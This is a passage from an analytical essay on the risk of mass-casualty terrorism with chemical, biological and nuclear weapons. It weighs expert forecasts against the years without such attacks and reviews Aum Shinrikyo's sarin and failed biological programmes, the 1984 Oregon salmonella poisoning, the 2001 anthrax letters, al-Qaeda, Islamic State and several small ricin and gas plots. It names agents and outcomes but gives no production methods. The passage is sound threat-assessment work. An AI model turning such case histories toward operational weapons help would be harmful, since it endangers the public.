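*The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005) is the best-known survey of expert opinion on these weapons. It reports answers from 85 of the 132 specialists whom Senator Lugar approached, and is probably the source of the 50% figure that Righetti cites. The chemical and biological questions concerned a "major" terrorist attack with "numerous fatalities", a looser standard than 1,000 deaths. The nuclear question covered attacks by governments as well as terrorists. The last column shows the chance of four consecutive five-year periods without an attack if the average five-year estimate had been correct throughout.

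| Type of attack | Within five years: average (median) | Within ten years: average (median) | Chance of four quiet periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 16.4% (10%) | 29.2% (20%) | 49% |
| Biological | 19.7% (10%) | 32.6% (20%) | 42% |
| Chemical | 20.1% (15%) | 30.5% (15%) | 41% |
| Radiological | 27.1% (25%) | 39.8% (40%) | 28% |

Lugar put the combined risk of an attack with any of the four weapon types at up to 50% over five years and 70% over ten. Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024), in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, could not reproduce those totals from the survey answers. They report that none of the attacks in the survey had occurred. This is clear for three of the types, but it is true of chemical weapons only if the chlorine bombings in Iraq are excluded.

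Booker and colleagues are too harsh on the individual answers when they judge the experts to have been poor predictors and argue that, with good judgement, most would have given five-year answers below 10%. An expert who answered 15% thought an attack unlikely, and if the true risk were 15% in each five-year period, there would be about a 50% chance of no attack in twenty years. The average answers look worse when combined. If the four risks were independent, these averages would imply only about a one in forty chance of twenty years without any of the attacks. Lugar warned that the risks were not independent, and nobody had asked the experts about twenty years, but as a group they seem to have been too pessimistic.

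Booker and colleagues made an illustrative calculation of how far the years without a nuclear attack should have lowered the survey estimates. Starting from the spread of the original answers, they found that the average five-year estimate fell only from 16.4% to 12.8%, and the ten-year estimate from 29.2% to 23.2%. They give these results little weight because the original answers were of doubtful quality. An unusual number of answers fell between 50% and 59%, which suggests that many respondents wrote 50%, perhaps to mean that they did not know. Lugar had said plainly that the survey was not a scientific poll. Even so, 105 of the 119 documents that Booker and colleagues found citing it used the results with little or no criticism.

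In December 2008 a commission that the US Congress had set up predicted that, unless the world acted decisively, terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere by the end of 2013, and that the weapon was more likely to be biological than nuclear. The Arms Control Association's *WMD Commission Issues Findings* noted that this prediction drew more attention and criticism than the commission's recommendations. The Cato Institute's *Predicting Alarmism* objected that the commissioners never explained in over 100 pages how they had arrived at the prediction, except to say that they had talked to many experts.

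The word "unless" makes the forecast hard to refute, since five years without an attack could mean either that it was wrong or that the world had acted. A report card from the Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism (2010) offers a partial check. Fourteen months into the period, the commissioners thought the risk was still growing. They saw real effort on nuclear weapons and some progress in preventing biological attacks, but gave the US government an F for its ability to respond quickly to a biological attack. By their account, the world had not yet acted decisively against the weapon that worried them most. Unless that changed sharply in the next four years, the biological part of the forecast was probably wrong from the start.

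One missed forecast of this kind is still weak evidence. A sceptic who put the chance of an attack at 5% gave a 95% probability to there being none, while the commissioners gave that outcome a little under 50%, so the result favours the sceptic by only about two to one. Three independent misses would raise that to about seven to one, but the forecasts by Allison, Lugar's experts and the Commission are far from independent. The Commission's five years fall within the decades the other two covered, so the same years without an attack count against all three. Allison also answered Lugar's survey, and the Commission's *The Clock Is Ticking* lists him as a commissioner.

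The misses also don't show which factor the forecasters got wrong. They may have overestimated how many groups would try or how able those groups were, or underestimated the defences. The Commission's stated reasons suggest that it overestimated ability. The report card describes developing and using biological weapons as well within terrorists' "present capabilities", but then says that al-Qaeda will acquire this capability *if* it recruits skilled bioscientists, which implies that it still lacked the people it needed.

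## Aum Shinrikyo: what the best-documented programme shows

The number of failures matters less than how close the most capable group came to a mass-casualty attack, and the most capable group known in detail is Aum Shinrikyo. *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* (Bleek, 2011) describes the Japanese cult's biological programme as the largest that any non-state actor is known to have run. The cult also made sarin and killed 22 people with it in two attacks. It was rich and wanted to kill many more, and the police barely interfered with it for five years.

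### A cult with money and a prophecy

Chizuo Matsumoto, a partly blind acupuncturist who later took the name Shoko Asahara, opened a yoga studio in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. It grew into a religious movement with about 4,000 members by 1989 and 10,000 in Japan by 1995, plus a large following in Russia. Members gave the cult much of their wealth, and some were top science students, according to The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo's legacy of toxic terror* (2018). Estimates of the cult's assets range from $300 million to more than $1 billion.

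In 1985 Asahara predicted an apocalypse that he and his followers could avert. Later he taught that it was inevitable and that only they would survive it, and finally that they should bring it about. Bleek thinks this last change followed the 1990 parliamentary elections, when the cult spent millions of dollars campaigning and won hardly any votes. *A Review of the Question of WMD Terrorism*, a sceptical survey from the University of Maryland, describes Asahara's aims as a war between the United States and Japan and the fall of the Japanese government.

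By then its members had already committed murder. In late 1988 a follower drowned by accident during a ritual, and Asahara, afraid of attention from the authorities, had the body burned in secret. Members murdered the dead man's best friend when he tried to leave. Later in 1989 they murdered a lawyer who represented members' families, along with his wife and one-year-old son. In Bleek's account, each crime made the next easier and made it harder for anyone involved to leave. About a dozen people in the inner circle carried out the killings and the later chemical and biological attacks. Ordinary members helped staff the production sites, and many of them probably did not know what the sites were for.

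Some of the cult's other projects were far-fetched. Members bought land in Australia, hoping to find uranium, and visited an archive in Serbia to look for Nikola Tesla's ideas about machines that cause earthquakes. They also bought a Russian military helicopter and equipment for making rifles.

### Where the evidence comes from

Most of what outsiders know about the programme's inner workings comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), now in its second edition. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told VICE that after the attacks of September 2001 people were debating in the abstract whether terrorists could build such weapons, although one group had already tried. He asked Japanese officials to pass on interview requests to imprisoned members, and some agreed. Bleek writes that nobody seems to have questioned them in detail about the biological work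 before then, because the authorities were more interested in the weapon that had killed people. Bleek worked on the early stages of the study, so his reading of it is informed but not wholly independent.

The team held 25 interviews in Tokyo between 2008 and 2012. Twenty were with just two men: Tomomasa Nakagawa, a doctor who had worked on the biological programme, and Masami Tsuchiya, the cult's chief chemist. Prison interviews lasted an hour at most, and the team could not record them. Letters supplemented the interviews, according to CNAS (2011), the Washington think tank that published the study. Seiichi Endo, who ran the biological programme, refused to take part.

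The study relies heavily on two death-row prisoners' memories of events about fifteen years earlier. Some of what the team heard is hard to believe. The researchers calculated from members' recollections that the cult had brewed 450 tonnes of one liquid, and Bleek suggests treating this figure with scepticism.

The main finding about the biological attacks is that they hurt nobody, and it doesn't depend on anyone's memory. No doctor reported a case, and scientists who later analysed the samples police had collected in 1993 found a harmless form of the bacterium. The reasons for the failure are less certain. Endo's training is documented, but much of the account of how his programme was run comes from former colleagues, and he never gave his own version.

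There is also little to check the interviews against. The Japanese police do not release details of their investigations and the courts do not release transcripts, as a journalist who covered the trials explains in *A Pivotal Year*. Asahara mostly made incoherent remarks at his trial and then stopped talking even to his lawyers (The Japan Times, 2018). Japan executed him and twelve followers, including Nakagawa, Tsuchiya and Endo, in July 2018. Shizue Takahashi, whose husband died in the subway attack, regretted this because she had wanted the followers to talk more, so that experts could learn from them how to prevent terrorism (NPR, 2018).

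### The biological attacks

The cult's first choice was botulinum toxin, a nerve poison that certain bacteria produce. In 1990 members released large amounts of what they believed was the toxin near two American naval bases, Narita airport, the parliament, the Imperial Palace and the headquarters of a rival religious group. Nobody fell ill and the authorities noticed nothing. Tests on mice had not clearly shown that the liquid was poisonous. One member fell into a tank of it and nearly drowned, but showed no symptoms of poisoning.

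After a break of more than a year, the cult turned to anthrax, and in 1993 it released its product over a residential part of Tokyo. Neighbours complained of a foul smell. Some birds and pets died, though perhaps from another cause, and once again nobody became ill, not even the members who had inhaled the material. The cult then went back to botulinum toxin and tried it on individuals and in a subway station, with no more success. A former senior member told Danzig that Asahara explained the failures by saying American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

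Much early writing about the programme exaggerated it. Leitenberg (1999), in *Aum Shinrikyo's efforts to produce biological weapons*, calls the literature a case study in the "serial propagation of misinformation", and traces much of Washington's interest in bioterrorism after 1995 to reports about this one cult. The exaggeration persists in The Strategist's 2018 article, which describes "large amounts" of botulinum toxin that turned out harmless because of crude production. Bleek thinks that the cult most likely never had the right bacteria. An assessor who relied on The Strategist's account would conclude that the group had a weapon and narrowly failed to use it, whereas Bleek's account implies that it had only a large quantity of harmless liquid.

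### The chemical attacks and their tolls

Chemical work went on alongside the biological work and gradually replaced it. Zanders (1999), in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, counts three releases of sarin within a year. The first, which he dates to March 1994, was a failed attempt to assassinate the leader of Soka Gakkai, a rival religious movement, and it contaminated the attackers. The second came on 27 June 1994 in the central Japanese city of Matsumoto, where the cult wanted to kill three judges who were about to rule in a case against it. The judges survived, but the sarin killed people living nearby. On 20 March 1995 members released sarin in five cars on three Tokyo subway lines during the morning rush hour.

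Published death tolls for these attacks differ, mainly because some victims died long afterwards. Zanders gives seven deaths for Matsumoto and 13 for Tokyo. *25 Years After the Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks*, a page by Japan's Public Security Intelligence Agency, gives eight and 13. The eighth Matsumoto victim died in 2008 after 14 years in a coma, and a fourteenth Tokyo victim died in 2020. Jiji Press' *Tokyo Sarin Attack Victims Remembered on 31st Anniversary*, from March 2026, gives 14 for Tokyo, although ABC News' *30 years after deadly Tokyo subway gassing* still gave 13 a year earlier. The best current total is therefore 22, about 2% of the threshold for a mass-casualty attack.

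The number of injured depends on the definition. For Tokyo, a glossary published alongside Bleek's paper gives 1,039, the Japanese agency gives more than 5,800 (the number of victims who received payments under a relief law), and Jiji Press gives more than 6,000. For Matsumoto, the agency gives 140, based on trial records, and The Strategist reports hundreds. The larger Tokyo figures are a poor guide to how close the attack came to killing 1,000 people, because most of those who went to hospital were not seriously hurt.

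The Strategist states, more confidently than the evidence allows, that the cult tested sarin on sheep at a remote station it had bought in Western Australia. Danzig told VICE that he found this believable, since the police had reportedly found 29 dead sheep with traces consistent with sarin. But he never obtained the police report and classed the claim as "unknown". He thought another suggestion, that the cult had gone there to test a nuclear bomb, extremely improbable.

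### Why one programme killed and the other did not

The biological and chemical programmes had the same leader and funds and faced the same police force, so the difference in their results is informative. Skill is the obvious candidate to explain it. Endo had studied veterinary medicine and then viruses, and had little experience of growing bacteria. Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports Danzig's view, given at the study's launch, that working with bacteria takes practice, whereas chemical work is familiar to a trained chemist. The cult had a trained chemist, and it could buy the equipment and materials for the chemical work on the open market, so export controls and similar measures did not hold it back much.

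The comparison between the chemical and biological programmes is imperfect. The chemical programme peaked later, when the cult had more money and more experience of clandestine work, and the people who described the two programmes were not neutral between them. Still, bad leadership can't fully explain the biological failure, because the chemists worked under the same leaders.

Poor management hurt both the chemical and biological programmes. Danzig and colleagues found that the cult assigned jobs by rank more than by skill, and that leaders insisted on doing the practical work themselves, even driving the trucks. Keeping the work within a small circle protected the secret, but nobody could ask an outsider for a second opinion. Leaders also exaggerated their progress to please Asahara. This may help to explain why the cult kept launching biological attacks with a product that its own tests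 had given it little reason to trust.

Disagreeing with Asahara was dangerous. Nakagawa told Danzig that after taking part in the murder of the lawyer's family, he went to Asahara in anguish. Asahara had him locked in a small cell for a month with videos of Asahara's sermons. Nakagawa said he never thought about the murder again while he was in the cult. People treated this way are unlikely to report that a favoured project isn't working.

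Asahara also changed his mind often. Bleek attributes the 1992 revival of the biological programme to Asahara's whims, since nothing outside the cult had prompted it, and describes the cult's weapons purchases as a series of short-lived enthusiasms. Members had little time to carry out orders. *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* (Rosenau 2001) concludes more generally that groups like Aum may be the least suited to biological weapons, because a paranoid and sometimes violent atmosphere full of fantasy harms scientific judgement.

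Fear of discovery hurt the cult's programme as much as haste did. It limited where the cult was willing to look for biological material, and twice led members to dismantle or destroy what they had made.

Bleek concludes that the biological failure was overdetermined, meaning that if the cult had got past one obstacle, another would probably have stopped it. This makes it harder to identify a single bottleneck. When several obstacles are each enough to stop a group, removing one changes very little, and the history of the failure can't show which of the others the group would have overcome next.

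### The police

Danzig and colleagues describe the Japanese police's pursuit of the cult as "remarkably lax". Relatives of recruits had been complaining to the police since 1989. The police did not connect the cult with the murder of the lawyer and his family, or with the Matsumoto attack, until after the subway attack, even though one of the targets in Matsumoto was a court hearing a case against the cult. In 1993, officers responding to the complaints about the smell in Tokyo took samples, but nobody tested them until after March 1995.

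Observers disagree about why the authorities did not act sooner. Bleek blames a mixture of incompetence and strict laws protecting religious organisations. Hirata (2001), a lawyer who had campaigned against the cult, thought the existing laws were adequate and that officials had used its religious status as a reason not to apply them. Hughes (1998), in *Japan's Aum Shinrikyo, the changing nature of terrorism*, points to security institutions that were still focused on Cold War threats and were not looking for one like this. The speed of the eventual police response gives Hirata's view some support, since police were raiding the cult's sites all over Japan within two days of the subway attack.

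Yet the same police force set the weapons programmes back badly, mostly without knowing it. In the autumn of 1990 officers arrested three of the cult's leaders for fraud over a land purchase, unaware that the cult was building a chemical weapons plant on the land. The leaders took the arrests as a sign that a raid was coming and dismantled their chemical and biological facilities. The biological work did not start again until 1992. A few months before the subway attack, the cult again feared discovery and destroyed its stock of sarin.

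Then in March 1995 the leaders learned that the police really were preparing to raid them. They ordered the subway attack, and the cult rushed to make new sarin for it. *A Review of the Question of WMD Terrorism* notes that the sarin was "hastily produced" and implies that this is partly why so few people died. If so, police pressure both prompted the attack and made it less deadly. Nobody knows what the cult would have done if it had kept its old stock and had no raid to fear, and more policing a little earlier might simply have produced the same hurried attack in January.

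A database would barely capture this kind of effect. The 1990 arrests probably delayed the cult more than any other event, but the police were investigating a property fraud, so the arrests were not an interdiction in the usual sense. Danzig called paranoia "an important disruptive factor" in such programmes. A group that expects a raid may dismantle its own laboratory, which looks from outside like a lack of ability.

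### Which explanation fits

Aum Shinrikyo is the clearest counterexample to the idea that nobody wants to kill on this scale. It is also a counterexample to substitution, because it had the means to make rifles but kept spending money on exotic weapons that did not work. However, one group in 35 years is compatible with a very low attempt rate. The aims of the individual attacks are also less clear than the prophecy. The first two releases of sarin were meant for a religious rival and three judges, and the third seems to have been meant at least partly to stop a police raid. Asahara never explained himself, so it is uncertain how many people he expected to die in any of them. The eight deaths in Matsumoto are therefore weak evidence that the cult was unable to kill more.

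Aum's biological programme was a very clear failure of capability, despite its money and three years of trying. The chemical programme is much harder to classify. With the invented figures used earlier, counting Aum's sarin as a failure nearly doubles the odds that attackers lack capability, while counting it as a working weapon divides them by 50, so the classification changes the odds about a hundredfold.

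The Strategist's article says that with a little more time or luck the cult could have killed tens of thousands. It offers no calculation for that figure, which is about a thousand times the number who died. But the 22 deaths don't show the limit of what the cult could do either, because the target in Matsumoto was narrow and the Tokyo attack was rushed. It seems safer to run any estimate under both assumptions than to choose one.

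Police did poorly at stopping Aum's attacks, but the cult's fear of them did much better at slowing its programmes. That effect may not be reliable, because it depended on the cult misreading a fraud inquiry in 1990. A calmer group might have carried on building.

### Three lessons from the same cult

Danzig's team took persistence as the main lesson. According to Fox News, Danzig said at the study's launch that terror groups can look "almost laughable" when they fail, but he compared the situation to Russian roulette, in which a player eventually reaches the loaded chamber. The team warned that other terrorists, given time for trial and error, are likely to develop such weapons, as Aum did.

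The comparison works only if the attempts are independent. The glossary published with Bleek's paper lists 18 chemical and biological attacks by the cult. If each had an independent 1% chance of using a weapon that could kill 1,000 people, the chance of at least one such attack in 18 would be about one in six, the same as pulling the trigger once on a six-chamber revolver with one round. But Aum's biological attacks were not independent, since the same people repeated much the same mistakes. Persistence helped when the cult switched to a different kind of weapon, for which it had the right specialist.

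The study also gives a rule of thumb for how long different weapons take: days for makers of conventional bombs, weeks for chemists, months for biologists and years for nuclear terrorists. The order is plausible, but Aum took longer than the rule predicts. Its biologists had worked on and off for more than three years without result. Even if its chemical work began in earnest only in 1993, as The Strategist has it, about a year passed before anyone died. The rule must describe groups more competent than Aum, and we can learn little about such groups from Aum's case.

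Bleek concludes that a successful biological attack is harder than public discussion suggests, but also that failure did not discourage Aum and the lack of any consequences encouraged it. A failed attack may therefore be a sign that a more effective one will follow, and Bleek suggests that the authorities respond firmly to small offences before larger ones follow. The advice fits this case well, since the cult had committed murder and fraud and carried out several botched attacks before Matsumoto. It is less clear how the advice would apply to a lone attacker, who may do nothing illegal until shortly before the attack.

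Leitenberg draws a lesson about threat assessment, arguing that exaggerated reports of the cult's biological work made bioterrorism look closer than it was, and that officials then planned around those reports. *A Review of the Question of WMD Terrorism* continues the argument a quarter of a century after the subway attack, noting that the mass-casualty attacks public figures forecast on the basis of Aum and the 2001 anthrax letters did not come. This is compatible with most of what Danzig and Bleek write. All of them agree that the biological programme failed and that biology was the harder route. They differ over whether the next group would do better, which a study of Aum can't settle.

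Bleek thinks that Aum's failure owed as much to bungling as to the difficulty of the weapons, so a more orderly group might get further. But few groups will have hundreds of millions of dollars and their own land that police are reluctant to enter, and Japan has since changed its laws. A group with half of Aum's advantages would have to be much more competent to get as far.

Rosenau's point about cults matters most for anyone using the case to estimate the rate of successful attacks. Multiplying an average attempt rate by an average chance of success assumes that the people who try are about as able as everyone else. In Aum, the beliefs that made mass killing attractive also led the cult to put a frightened doctor and a misplaced virologist in charge of the laboratory. If that is typical, the groups most willing to try are the least likely to succeed, and the true rate of successful attacks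 is lower than the product of the averages. One cult can't establish that this is typical, and Aum's chemists show that such a group may still include someone competent.

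## Where other programmes and plots stopped

Aum Shinrikyo had more money and freedom than almost any other group that has tried to make these weapons, so it is a poor guide to how most plots end. The groups in the other well-known cases range from a commune that wanted to win a county election to an army that held a large city. These cases are easy to misread because officials and reporters tend to describe each one as a massacre that nearly happened.

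### How to read a case

For every case, an assessor can ask what the people wanted, what skill and resources they had, how far they got, and what ended the effort.

The first question has to include how many deaths the group wanted, since the three-factor formula defines a serious attempt as one meant to kill at least 1,000 people. For the second, it helps to record what the group actually had, because reports often list what it was looking for instead. The third needs a scale, and a simple one runs from interest to active work, then to a material that does what the group wants, and finally to use.

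The hardest question is what ended the effort, because the event that ended a plot may not be the obstacle that was holding it back. If police arrest a group after a year of fruitless work, they have stopped the plot, but the arrest doesn't show whether the group would have eventually killed someone or kept failing. Statisticians call such an observation censored, because it was cut short before the outcome was known. It is weaker evidence about the group's ability than if the group had failed on its own.

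The answers also depend on who supplied them. A court's finding after a contested trial deserves more weight than a prosecutor's charge, and a charge more than an anonymous briefing. In March 2003 the Congressional Research Service listed a reported ricin plot by six Algerians in London among the signs of growing terrorist capability. Government scientists found no ricin in the flat, so an assessor who coded the case from the first reports would have recorded a toxin that was not there. In 2005 a jury convicted one man of conspiring to cause a public nuisance and acquitted four others. Leitenberg (2018), in *A Review of the Question of Weapons of Mass Destruction (WMD) Terrorism*, dismisses all the reported al-Qaeda ricin efforts in Europe as spurious or trivial.

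### Oregon, 1984

In the autumn of 1984, followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh put salmonella in salad bars at ten restaurants in The Dalles, a small town in Oregon. Health officials counted 751 cases. At least 45 people went to hospital, and nobody died. The group had built a commune nearby, and its leaders were rehearsing a plan to keep local voters at home during that November's county election so that their own candidates could win.

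The commune had a nurse, a medical laboratory and plenty of privacy, which was enough for what its leaders wanted. They never carried out the main attack. They gave up on the election after county officials made it hard to register the homeless people the commune had brought in as extra voters.

Nobody caught them at the time. Health investigators blamed poor hygiene among restaurant workers, although a local congressman publicly accused the commune. The truth emerged about a year later, when Rajneesh fell out with his secretary and accused her and her associates of a series of crimes. The secretary and the nurse went to prison.

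The attackers chose an illness that rarely kills, so this should not be counted as a failed mass-casualty attack. But it is good evidence that a biological attack can pass for a natural outbreak. Hundreds of people fell ill, and the professionals who investigated settled on the wrong explanation.

### The anthrax letters

The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people and made 17 others ill. In February 2010 the Justice Department closed the case, concluding that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's main biodefence laboratory, had acted alone. By then, investigators had interviewed more than 10,000 witnesses and carried out 80 searches.

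Ivins never stood trial because he killed himself in July 2008, when prosecutors were about to indict him. KUNC's *FBI Faulted For Overstating Science In Anthrax Case* (2011) describes the case against him as largely circumstantial. He had anthrax spores in his laboratory and made unusual visits there at night shortly before the attacks, but nobody saw him prepare the spores or post the letters. Investigators suggested that he wanted to revive support for an anthrax vaccine he had worked on, which is plausible but far from proved. The FBI had earlier wrongly suspected another scientist, Steven Hatfill, and investigated him for years. In 2008 the government agreed to pay him about $5.8 million.

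The FBI said that genetic evidence linked the letters to a flask in Ivins's charge. Independent reviewers, whom the FBI had asked to assess its science, concluded in the National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011) that the evidence was consistent with that link but did not rule out other sources. They also wanted samples from an overseas site re-examined, as these had given inconsistent signs of the same strain. The reviewers took no position on Ivins's guilt and had not seen the classified material.

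The Justice Department replied that the committee had not examined the evidence from ordinary detective work. That is a fair answer on Ivins's guilt, since the science was only part of the case. But it doesn't support another FBI claim, that only he had the skill to prepare the spores. The panel disputed that as well, according to KUNC.

Leitenberg treats the attribution as settled, but "probable" seems a better word because no court ever tested the case. For an assessor, whether the sender was an insider matters more than the sender's name. If the sender was an outsider with no special access, the view that non-state actors lack biological skill is much weaker than most of the literature suggests.

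The sender's aim is also uncertain, but it probably wasn't to kill as many people as possible, because the letters alerted readers that something was wrong and the first batch told them to take penicillin. If the aim was to cause fear, the letters succeeded. The Congressional Research Service cites a count in which hoaxes rose from 25 in 2000 to 603 in 2001, while real chemical and biological incidents fell from 48 to 25.

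### Al-Qaeda before and after the invasion

Al-Qaeda's motive is much clearer. Osama bin Laden said in 1998 that acquiring weapons of mass destruction was a religious duty, and the attacks of September 2001 showed that the group was willing to kill thousands.

Al-Qaeda's biological work in Afghanistan was poor. Leitenberg, drawing on declassified documents, calls it "mildly serious". The group paid a Pakistani microbiologist to obtain equipment and a pathogen, but he failed. Two retired Pakistani nuclear scientists also gave advice, but as far as anyone knows it didn't help the biological work. The man in charge was a Malaysian with an American bachelor's degree who had tested blood and urine samples in his country's army. In Leitenberg's view, he was unqualified and achieved nothing, and the group never had a form of anthrax that could cause disease.

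In 2003, the Congressional Research Service reported that coalition forces had found traces of ricin and anthrax at five or six sites in Afghanistan. It also relayed press accounts that documents seized with Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, al-Qaeda's operations chief, showed surprising technical sophistication and included production timetables. A timetable is evidence of a plan, but a group can write one without being able to follow it.

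Leitenberg may still be somewhat too dismissive. In 2005, a presidential commission on American intelligence failures concluded that the biological programme had been further along than analysts believed before the war. The two judgements are compatible, because the analysts had known very little, and the programme could have been more advanced than they believed without having produced a weapon.

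The invasion in October 2001 ended al-Qaeda's work in Afghanistan. The group lost its laboratories and its safe haven, and Malaysian police arrested the man in charge when he went home that December. This supports the explanation that defences work. But the group had already worked for perhaps two years with little interference and got nowhere, because it lacked the right people and materials, which supports the capability explanation. That evidence is weaker than it would be if the programme had failed without being stopped, since Aum kept going for longer than two years and al-Qaeda might have found a better scientist in year four.

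Later events are harder to interpret. George Tenet, who ran the CIA at the time, wrote in a 2007 memoir that al-Qaeda's deputy leader had called off a plan to release poison gas on the New York subway in 2003 because he had something better in mind. If his account is true, a group that wanted to kill on a large scale turned down a chemical attack. But the account rests on secret intelligence, and nobody has established how capable the cell was.

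The weapon in a 2004 plot in Jordan by Abu Musab al-Zarqawi's network was labelled chemical but was essentially a conventional bomb. Jordanian officials said that a chemical truck bomb could have killed 80,000 people. Leitenberg obtained the list of what was on the trucks and found a very large amount of explosive material and very little pesticide. The plotters may well have intended a massacre all the same.

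### Two chemical efforts in Iraq

Two insurgent groups in Iraq tried to make chemical weapons about a decade apart, and comparing them is more useful than studying either alone.

The al-Abud network formed after the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. Its members included former security officials of Saddam Hussein's government, and sympathetic businessmen bought chemicals for it. The network recruited two chemists in turn to make chemical weapons for use against coalition forces. Both were incompetent, according to Leitenberg, and produced nothing it could use in such attacks. By June 2004 the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team looking for Saddam's weapons, had broken up the network. The team's report described a mature and severe threat. Leitenberg calls that description false, and the chemists' failure supports him.

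The Islamic State began with chlorine and other industrial chemicals in 2014. In 2015 it made sulphur mustard, a blister agent from the First World War. Leitenberg considers this the first time a non-state group had made a chemical warfare agent since Aum made sarin, about 22 years earlier. The mustard was of poor quality and production was slow. The group promised to defend Mosul, Iraq's second city, with sustained chemical attacks, but never carried them out.

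Estimates of how often the Islamic State used chemicals are unreliable. Leitenberg reports a private tally of 76 alleged incidents up to October 2017, 48 in Iraq and 28 in Syria. Mustard was involved in 17 of them, and the chemical was unspecified in 31. International inspectors verified only a handful of the mustard incidents. Leitenberg warns that the figures may be much too high, because they came from the Syrian government and the Islamic State, which both had reasons to exaggerate.

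He also writes that there were no reported deaths, but that is slightly too low. International inspectors thought it very likely that a baby died after an attack on the Syrian town of Marea in August 2015, and a young girl died after an attack on the Iraqi town of Taza in 2016. Even so, the known toll is tiny for a group with tens of thousands of fighters.

The al-Abud network and the Islamic State both had money and chemicals, but only the Islamic State had a competent specialist and a safe place to work. Leitenberg thinks a single French recruit was responsible for the mustard. Others probably helped, since an Iraqi geologist whom American forces captured in 2016 later told *The Washington Post* that he had worked on the programme. Either way, the Islamic State seems to have had few skilled people, and it still got further than the al-Abud network did with two chemists in hiding. The comparison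 can't separate the effect of better people from that of a safe place to work, because the Islamic State gained both at once.

### Three small cells

In Sydney in 2017, two brothers, Khaled and Mahmoud Khayat, took instructions from an Islamic State commander in Syria, and the group sent them bomb parts by air freight. They hid the bomb in luggage for a flight to Abu Dhabi, but it never got past the check-in desk, apparently because the bag was too heavy. The brothers then turned to a device that would release a toxic gas.

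Plotters who switch weapons usually go from gas to bombs, but here the failure of a bomb led the brothers to consider gas. A foreign intelligence service tipped off the Australian authorities, who arrested them at the end of July. Police said the brothers were a long way from a working gas device. Courts convicted both men and sentenced them to 40 and 36 years in prison.

In June 2018, German police arrested a Tunisian man in Cologne, and later his German wife. He had been in touch with Islamic State supporters and had tried to reach Syria. He had made a small amount of ricin at home and meant to combine it with a bomb, but he had not settled on a time or place. American intelligence had reportedly noticed his online purchases and warned the Germans. In 2020, a court in Düsseldorf sentenced him to ten years in prison and his wife to eight.

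The Cologne plotter got further than the men in Sydney because he had some of the toxin. His case is weak evidence against the idea that home-made plots always fail for lack of skill. It does not show that he could have killed 1,000 people, and the bomb would have been dangerous even without the toxin.

The most recent case is still before the courts. On 5 May 2026 India's National Investigation Agency announced charges against a doctor from Hyderabad and two men from Uttar Pradesh. News On AIR's *NIA chargesheets doctor, 2 others in ISIS-linked bio-terror plot* (2026) reports the agency's claim that they planned a mass poisoning with ricin in public places. IBTimes UK's *Doctor Charged in ISIS-Linked 'Bio-Terror' Plot* (2026) covered the same charges in September, along with a refusal of bail.

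South First's *NIA files charges against three, including Hyderabad doctor, over bioterrorism conspiracy* (2026) reports allegations that foreign handlers linked to the Islamic State promised to make the doctor their leader in South Asia, and that he turned his home into a secret laboratory. The other two allegedly collected money and weapons from a hiding place, scouted locations and swore allegiance to the group. Officers had arrested the doctor at a toll plaza in November 2025 with illegal weapons and four litres of castor oil in his car.

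The doctor's brother gave reporters a different account, saying that callers had offered the doctor well-paid work processing oil and that he probably did not know what it was for. Telangana Today's *Hyderabad doctor's house searched by Gujarat ATS in terror conspiracy probe* (2025) also reports the brother's account of the arrest, in which men the doctor took for police put a bag in his car, and officers who stopped him moments later found a pistol in it. Castor oil is an ordinary commercial product, so its presence fits both accounts.

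The arrests and charges are facts, but the plot, the handlers and the laboratory were still allegations in September, when the court had not reached a verdict. Early in the investigation, in November 2025, ThePrint's *Deadly recipe, unfinished plan* reported that investigators were still trying to establish how pure the substance was, and that the plan and target were unclear. A laboratory result showing ricin would settle part of the question about the doctor's ability, but it would not show what he thought he was making it for.

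In all three cases, the authorities describe contact with Islamic State members or supporters abroad. Such remote advice is probably the closest precedent for help from a chatbot. It did not produce a working chemical or biological weapon in Sydney, and it left a trail of messages and parcels.

### Where each effort ended

A question mark follows each doubtful entry.

| Case | Motive | Ability | Interdiction | Outcome |
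|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rajneeshees, 1984 | Winning a local election | Enough for that aim | None at the time | 751 ill, no deaths; leaders dropped the main attack |
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | Fear, or support for a vaccine (?) | Expert insider (?) | None before the attack | 5 deaths, 17 others ill |
| Al-Qaeda in Afghanistan, to 2001 | Mass killing | Poor; no usable pathogen (?) | None until the invasion | Unfinished, no weapon |
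| Al-Qaeda after the invasion | Mass killing | Mostly plans on paper (?) | Loss of haven, arrests | No attack; one plan called off (?) |
| Al-Abud network, 2003–04 | Killing coalition troops | Money and chemicals, no competent chemist | American-led team broke it up | No usable weapon |
| Islamic State, 2014–17 | Advantage in battle, fear | Small amounts of poor-quality agent | Military defeat | 76 alleged attacks (?), very few deaths |
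| Sydney, 2017 | Destroying an airliner, then a gas attack | Far from a working gas device | Foreign tip, arrests | No attack, two convictions |
| Cologne, 2018 | Killing people with a bomb and ricin | Made a small amount of toxin | Foreign tip, arrests | No attack, two convictions |
| India, 2025 | Mass poisoning (?) | Home production of ricin (?) | Arrests | No attack, no verdict by September 2026 |

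Al-Qaeda's is the only effort in the table that was clearly a serious attempt at a mass-casualty attack. Aum's brings the total to two in the 35 years from 1990 to 2024. The imagined world in which few people try would produce 1.4 such attempts over that period, and the worlds with two attempts a year would produce 70. Some serious attempts must have stayed secret, but about 97% of them would have to be secret for the true number to be 70.

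Aum's and al-Qaeda's biological programmes are also weaker evidence of incompetence than their reputation suggests. On the earlier figures, their failures together favour the capability explanation by at most about 4 to 1, and the true ratio is lower because the invasion cut al-Qaeda's work short.

The table is a selection of famous cases, not a random sample. Every plot in it lacked something it needed, since a plot that lacked nothing would have killed 1,000 people and would not belong in the table. The cases can still be informative if we look at which obstacle was missing and what happened without it, and two of them are unusual in this respect.

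### The insider

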